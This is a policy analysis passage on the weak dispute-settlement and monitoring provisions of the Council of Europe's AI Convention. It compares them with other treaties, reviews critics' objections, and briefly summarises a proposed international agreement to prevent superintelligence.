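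However, the WTO's standing appeals tribunal, the Appellate Body, has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments. A losing government can now leave a case unresolved by appealing to a body with no members. Some WTO members, including the EU, China, Canada, Japan and the UK, have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves. Even a compulsory system can therefore depend on its members' continuing cooperation.

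The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has strong verification rules. Members declare their weapons and relevant chemical plants, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons check them. Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member country. The inspected country can protect sensitive areas but cannot refuse the inspection. The organisation's Executive Council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote of all its members within twelve hours.

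Inspectors had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile by 2023. No government has requested a challenge inspection, perhaps because a mistaken accusation would be embarrassing and because members have other ways to raise suspicions.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can suspend a violator's rights and refer serious cases to the United Nations. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights after investigators found that its air force had used chemical weapons. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions, but in 2017 Russia and China vetoed a proposal to sanction Syria over its chemical attacks. For ordinary disputes, Article XIV provides for negotiation or other peaceful means of the parties' choice. The parties can refer a dispute to the International Court of Justice only "by mutual consent".

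### The treaties side by side

The table covers the main procedure under each treaty. For the Istanbul and Chemical Weapons Conventions, that is monitoring or inspection rather than the dispute clause.

| Treaty | Who can start a case | Can the other side refuse? | Does the outcome bind? | What follows non-compliance | Recorded use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Convention | A Party | Yes, any particular method | Only if both sides choose a binding method | Nothing specified | None, not yet in force |
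| Budapest Convention | A member government | Yes, any particular method | Only if both sides choose a binding method | Nothing specified | No known dispute |
| Convention 108+ | The members' committee, through a review | No | No | Recommendations | None, not in force in May 2026 |
| Istanbul Convention | GREVIO, through an evaluation | No | No | Published criticism and recommendations | Dozens of evaluations |
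| UN climate convention and Paris Agreement | A member government | Not conciliation, after twelve months | No, unless both sides have accepted a court or arbitration | Nothing specified | No conciliation or court case under Article 14 |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime | A member state | Only if either side has opted out | Yes | The winner of a case at the International Court of Justice can turn to the Security Council | None |
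| European Convention on Human Rights | An individual, organisation or member state | No | Yes | Supervision by the Committee of Ministers and, at worst, expulsion from the Council of Europe | More than 25,000 judgments |
| WTO agreements | A member government | No, but a loser can stall the case by appealing | Yes, once members adopt the report | Authorised retaliation | More than 600 complaints |
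| Chemical Weapons Convention | A member, by demanding an inspection | No, unless the Executive Council stops it | No, inspectors report facts | Suspension of rights and referral to the UN | Thousands of routine inspections, no challenge inspections |

### How common such clauses are

Many treaties have no dispute clause. Koremenos (2020), in *The Continent of International Law*, examined a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, and found dispute provisions in about half. The share was under a third for environmental agreements and about twice that for human rights agreements. Like most human rights treaties, the AI Convention has a dispute clause, but these figures count even weak provisions.

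Compulsory procedures are the exception in international agreements, according to Guzman's *The Cost of Credibility*. The paper's explanation is that a mandatory clause makes the consequences of a violation more severe, so compliance is more likely, but when a violation happens anyway, the clause leaves the parties worse off overall. Governments often prefer to keep control even when the likely disputes are easy to foresee. Of 186 bilateral treaties on maritime boundaries signed between 1960 and 2008, only 76 mentioned dispute settlement, and 56 of those specified negotiation between the two governments.

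A further difficulty with human rights treaties is that governments cannot easily see how others treat their own people. In an earlier working paper, also called *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos (2009) found that uncertainty about other governments' behaviour affected more than half of human rights agreements but was rare in economic ones. An exporter notices a new tariff and complains to its government, but a foreign government may never learn that an algorithm has wrongly refused someone a benefit. Monitoring therefore matters more here than in trade.

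Article 29 is a weak but ordinary dispute clause, similar in strength to those in the Budapest, Istanbul and Chemical Weapons Conventions. It adds little, because the UN Charter already requires member states to settle their disputes peacefully. The AI Convention is more unusual for its weak monitoring. Its Parties must report, but they have not agreed to be evaluated, as the members of Convention 108+ will be, and independent experts will examine their reports only if the Conference arranges it. Article 24(2) lets the Conference decide how reporting works, so it could add a review without amending the treaty, much as the Budapest Convention's members did.

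## Why critics call the Convention's enforcement weak, and the replies

Many critics call the AI Convention's enforcement weak, but almost none discuss Article 29. They object to vague duties, the lack of independent oversight, and the freedom governments have over private companies and national security. A case against the dispute clause has to draw on these broader complaints, and some of them are as much a reason to oppose a stronger clause as to support one.

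### Who objected, and to what

Much of the criticism came in March 2024, as the negotiations were ending. On 11 March, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2024), which oversees privacy in the EU's institutions, warned that the draft could prove a "missed opportunity". The Supervisor said the provisions were so general and "largely declarative" that countries would inevitably apply them differently, and that the draft prohibited no use of AI outright. The Supervisor had itself worked on the treaty as part of the EU's delegation. Its statement did not mention disputes between governments.

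Three days later the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI), an observer at the talks, objected to the lack of "sufficiently robust and independent oversight mechanisms". ENNHRI meant oversight both by the Council of Europe and within each country. Europe's equality bodies also wanted independent oversight and enforcement, according to Equinet's *Safeguarding equality in Europe*.

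A committee of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, whose members come from national parliaments, collected many of the objections in a report that April. The Assembly then proposed eleven amendments, none of them to the dispute clause. One would have given national oversight bodies explicit powers to investigate and to act on complaints, but the final text omits it.

After the treaty opened for signature, Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* quoted lawyers at Bird & Bird, who saw "no strict enforcement criteria" beyond the duty to report and thought this could limit the treaty's impact. The article mentioned that governments have a way to settle disputes but did not assess it. It also cited Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, who considered the treaty not especially binding because governments can choose how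 to apply it to companies. That goes a little too far, because a duty can bind a government even if no court can enforce it, and every Party must at least address the risks from companies and report on what it has done.

Stoyanova, who does not discuss Article 29, traces how the Convention's drafts lost protections. The first draft, from June 2022, gave people a right to human review of certain decisions and a right to know when they were dealing with an AI system. It also provided for national supervisory authorities and a procedure for banning systems. By July 2023 the negotiators had removed those rights and the banning procedure, and had changed "authorities" to "mechanisms". In December they dropped the reference to supervision.

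ENNHRI commented on the clause itself in the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). This restricted document became public with *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a report on the talks by the civil liberties group Statewatch. In its markup, ENNHRI kept the references to arbitration and the International Court of Justice, which both sides would have had to agree to use, and did not ask for a compulsory procedure. ENNHRI wanted much stronger oversight, but it was apparently content to let governments choose how to settle their own disputes.

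### No government can be forced into court

Because a Party can refuse every binding procedure, the other side has a weaker position in negotiations. In the hypothetical dispute over British recruitment software, for example, the EU could not credibly threaten to go to court.

The usual reply is that a compulsory clause might have kept some governments out of the treaty. Negotiators did make similar trades on other issues. Hoxtell (2025) drew on interviews about the talks for *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* and found that many governments preferred a treaty that more countries could join to a stricter one. These included the European Commission and EU members such as Germany and France, which the EU's AI Act would bind in any case. The United States insisted that it could sign only if governments were free to decide whether to apply the treaty's obligations to companies.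 Canada, Japan and the UK supported the US position.

None of this evidence concerns the dispute clause. The main conflicts Hoxtell describes were over companies and national security. In 2025, Stoyanova asked the negotiating committee's secretariat for more documents, and the secretariat replied that governments' positions were not public. The United States had wanted a closed drafting group to keep those positions from becoming public, according to a press report cited by Statewatch.

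Japan's position is one of the few that leaked. In its comments in the Council of Europe compilation, Japan listed 16 paragraphs of the first draft as too ambitious, including four on national supervisory authorities. It did not list the dispute clause, but that clause did not force anyone to go to court, so the omission does not show how Japan would have reacted to a compulsory one.

The drafters could also have protected participation by letting governments opt out of compulsory arbitration, as the UN Convention against Cybercrime does. Norway, Switzerland and Japan already accept the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in general, so a compulsory clause would have added little risk for them. The United States, which ended its general acceptance in 1986, could have opted out. Hoxtell considers American ratification highly unlikely under President Trump, so the concessions the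 United States won may have achieved little.

### Governments rarely sue over other people's rights

Article 29 relies on governments to complain, and the Strasbourg court's record suggests that they would rarely do so on behalf of other people. In trade, a government opens its market in exchange for access to others, so it has its own reason to enforce the agreement. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* points out that human rights treaties involve no such exchange. They therefore rely on reporting, monitoring and individual complaints. The AI Convention requires reports but has no international procedure for individual complaints.

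The Convention's defenders can reply that people harmed by AI should seek help through the domestic remedies and oversight bodies that Articles 14 and 26 require. This makes sense because a rejected job applicant, for example, needs a quick decision from a regulator or court, which a dispute between foreign ministries would not provide.

But the domestic route has gaps too. A Party's duty to ensure that information about AI systems is on record covers only systems that could "significantly" affect human rights, and Stoyanova asks who decides which systems those are. Under Article 15(2), a Party need only "seek to ensure" that people know they are dealing with AI, and someone who does not know is unlikely to complain. The treaty does not connect the oversight bodies in Article 26 with the remedies in Article 14, so a country's regulator may have no role in complaints. The EDPS did not expect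 the treaty to apply directly in national law, which would leave people dependent on the legislation their government passes.

The largest gap concerns private companies, because a Party that chooses "other appropriate measures" for them does not have to apply Article 14. The UK made that choice in the invented dispute, so applicants rejected by the British software might have no remedy under the Convention at home. British discrimination or data protection law could still help them, but to have the Convention itself enforced, they would need another government to complain.

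### The governments review one another

The Conference of the Parties consists of representatives of the governments whose conduct it reviews. The International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation, argued in its 2022 comments (also in the Council of Europe compilation) that state delegates would lack the expertise and independence for the job. It proposed a committee of independent experts modelled on GREVIO, the group that monitors the Istanbul Convention. The Istanbul Bar Association suggested a European authority of experts that could make recommendations to governments but not give instructions to national regulators. The negotiators adopted neither proposal.

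The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly was more hopeful. In an opinion adopted on 18 April 2024, it asked the Conference to review how all Parties deal with the risks from private companies. It believed that reporting, peer pressure and a "dynamic interpretation" of the treaty would bring progress over time, even in countries that chose not to apply the full obligations to companies. Dynamic interpretation means reading the same words as requiring more as standards rise, so a voluntary code that seemed adequate in 2027 might no longer be enough in 2035.

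The Assembly's rapporteur on the treaty, the Icelandic parliamentarian Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, would have preferred an explicit power of review, but she concluded in her committee report that the Conference could rely on its powers to identify problems and make recommendations. She also quoted Jan Kleijssen, a former Council of Europe director, who was unhappy with the final draft but credited similar committees with making the data protection and cybercrime treaties "effective global benchmarks".

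The cybercrime committee shows that governments can review one another usefully. But peer pressure depends on reliable information, and governments have an interest in making themselves look good. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* reports that public health experts routinely question the reliability of countries' self-assessments, and it recommends combining self-reports with independent review. The AI Convention requires only self-reports, and those reports do not have to cover the national security activities it exempts.

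The first Parties can strengthen the Convention's enforcement, because they will write the Conference's rules and their reports will set an example. But they may hesitate to ask for much. Hoxtell warns that demanding disclosure could discourage other countries from ratifying.

### A court might find few breaches

Even a court with compulsory jurisdiction might rarely rule against a Party. ENNHRI complained that phrases such as "seek to ensure" and "where appropriate" would make the duties hard to enforce. Stoyanova also finds the central duty, in Article 4, unclear. It requires measures to ensure that AI activities are consistent with human rights obligations, and the Explanatory Report calls this an "obligation of result", but harm alone does not put a state in breach of human rights law. A court would also ask whether the government knew or should have known of the risk, could have prevented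 the harm, and could reasonably have been expected to do so. A government with even modest rules could therefore often defend itself.

A stronger dispute clause alone might therefore change little, and could backfire. If a tribunal ruled that a voluntary code was within the UK's discretion, Norway would be worse off than if the dispute had stayed unresolved. Other governments could then cite the ruling to defend their own voluntary codes.

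On the other hand, courts can make vague duties more precise. The European Convention on Human Rights protects "private life" without defining it, and the Strasbourg court has developed detailed rules on surveillance from those words. Stoyanova herself argues that general wording does not necessarily mean weaker obligations. The EU's AI Act has a detailed category of "high-risk" systems, but a system can fall outside it if, for example, it performs only a "narrow procedural task", and companies and regulators can argue at length about what that phrase means. The AI Convention has no such category, so a system cannot avoid its duties this way.

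Some of the Convention's duties are already clear. A Party that never submitted a report or had no oversight body would plainly be in breach. A court could confirm the breach, but the Conference could point it out sooner and at much lower cost.

### Whether enforcement makes treaties work

Critics usually assume that stronger enforcement would make the Convention more effective. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, is the largest review of the evidence and gives them some support. The team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records, as Hoffman recounted for Democracy Without Borders. They found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties and statistically combined the results of the 82 better ones.

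Most treaties had not achieved what their drafters intended, but trade and finance treaties consistently had. The team also looked for features that might help treaties in other fields, including human rights. Of the features negotiators can change, only enforcement mechanisms showed any promise.

The study is weaker evidence for a compulsory court clause than it first appears. Its significance statement lists treaties with enforcement mechanisms among the successes, but elsewhere it credits enforcement only with the "potential" to help. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, is similarly cautious in its advice to policymakers. The 224 studies also cover only a small part of the more than 250,000 treaties in existence. Finally, governments choose which treaties include enforcement. If they accept it mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, their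 commitment could explain the better results.

"Enforcement" can also cover much more than courts. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, a research plan that appears to come from the same project, defines it to include legal penalties, fines and "naming and shaming". By that definition, a critical report by GREVIO might count as enforcement.

The 2022 review also found that successful treaties worked more by influencing what governments regard as normal behaviour than through slower legal processes. This supports the Parliamentary Assembly's trust in peer pressure over compulsory jurisdiction.

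### A draft treaty with inspections and penalties

Some proposals for governing advanced AI go much further than Article 29. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Aaron Scher and three co-authors designed it for a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban AI training runs above a set amount of computing power and place large clusters of AI chips under monitoring.

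Article 29 provides for neither inspections nor penalties. Under a proposed agreement to prevent superintelligence, by contrast, a member that suspected another of cheating could demand an explanation, and inspectors could visit suspicious sites. Members could sanction any country that tried to build superintelligence, even one that had not joined, and as a last resort could sabotage or attack its facilities.

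Most of these procedures would not suit the AI Convention. Inspectors can count chips and check what is running on them, but they cannot measure in the same way whether a remedy is "effective" or a measure "appropriate". No one would threaten force over a code for recruitment software, either. A duty to answer another government's questions by a fixed date would transfer more easily, since it requires no inspectors and lets both sides refuse to go to court. The full proposal is far from adoption, and its authors acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.
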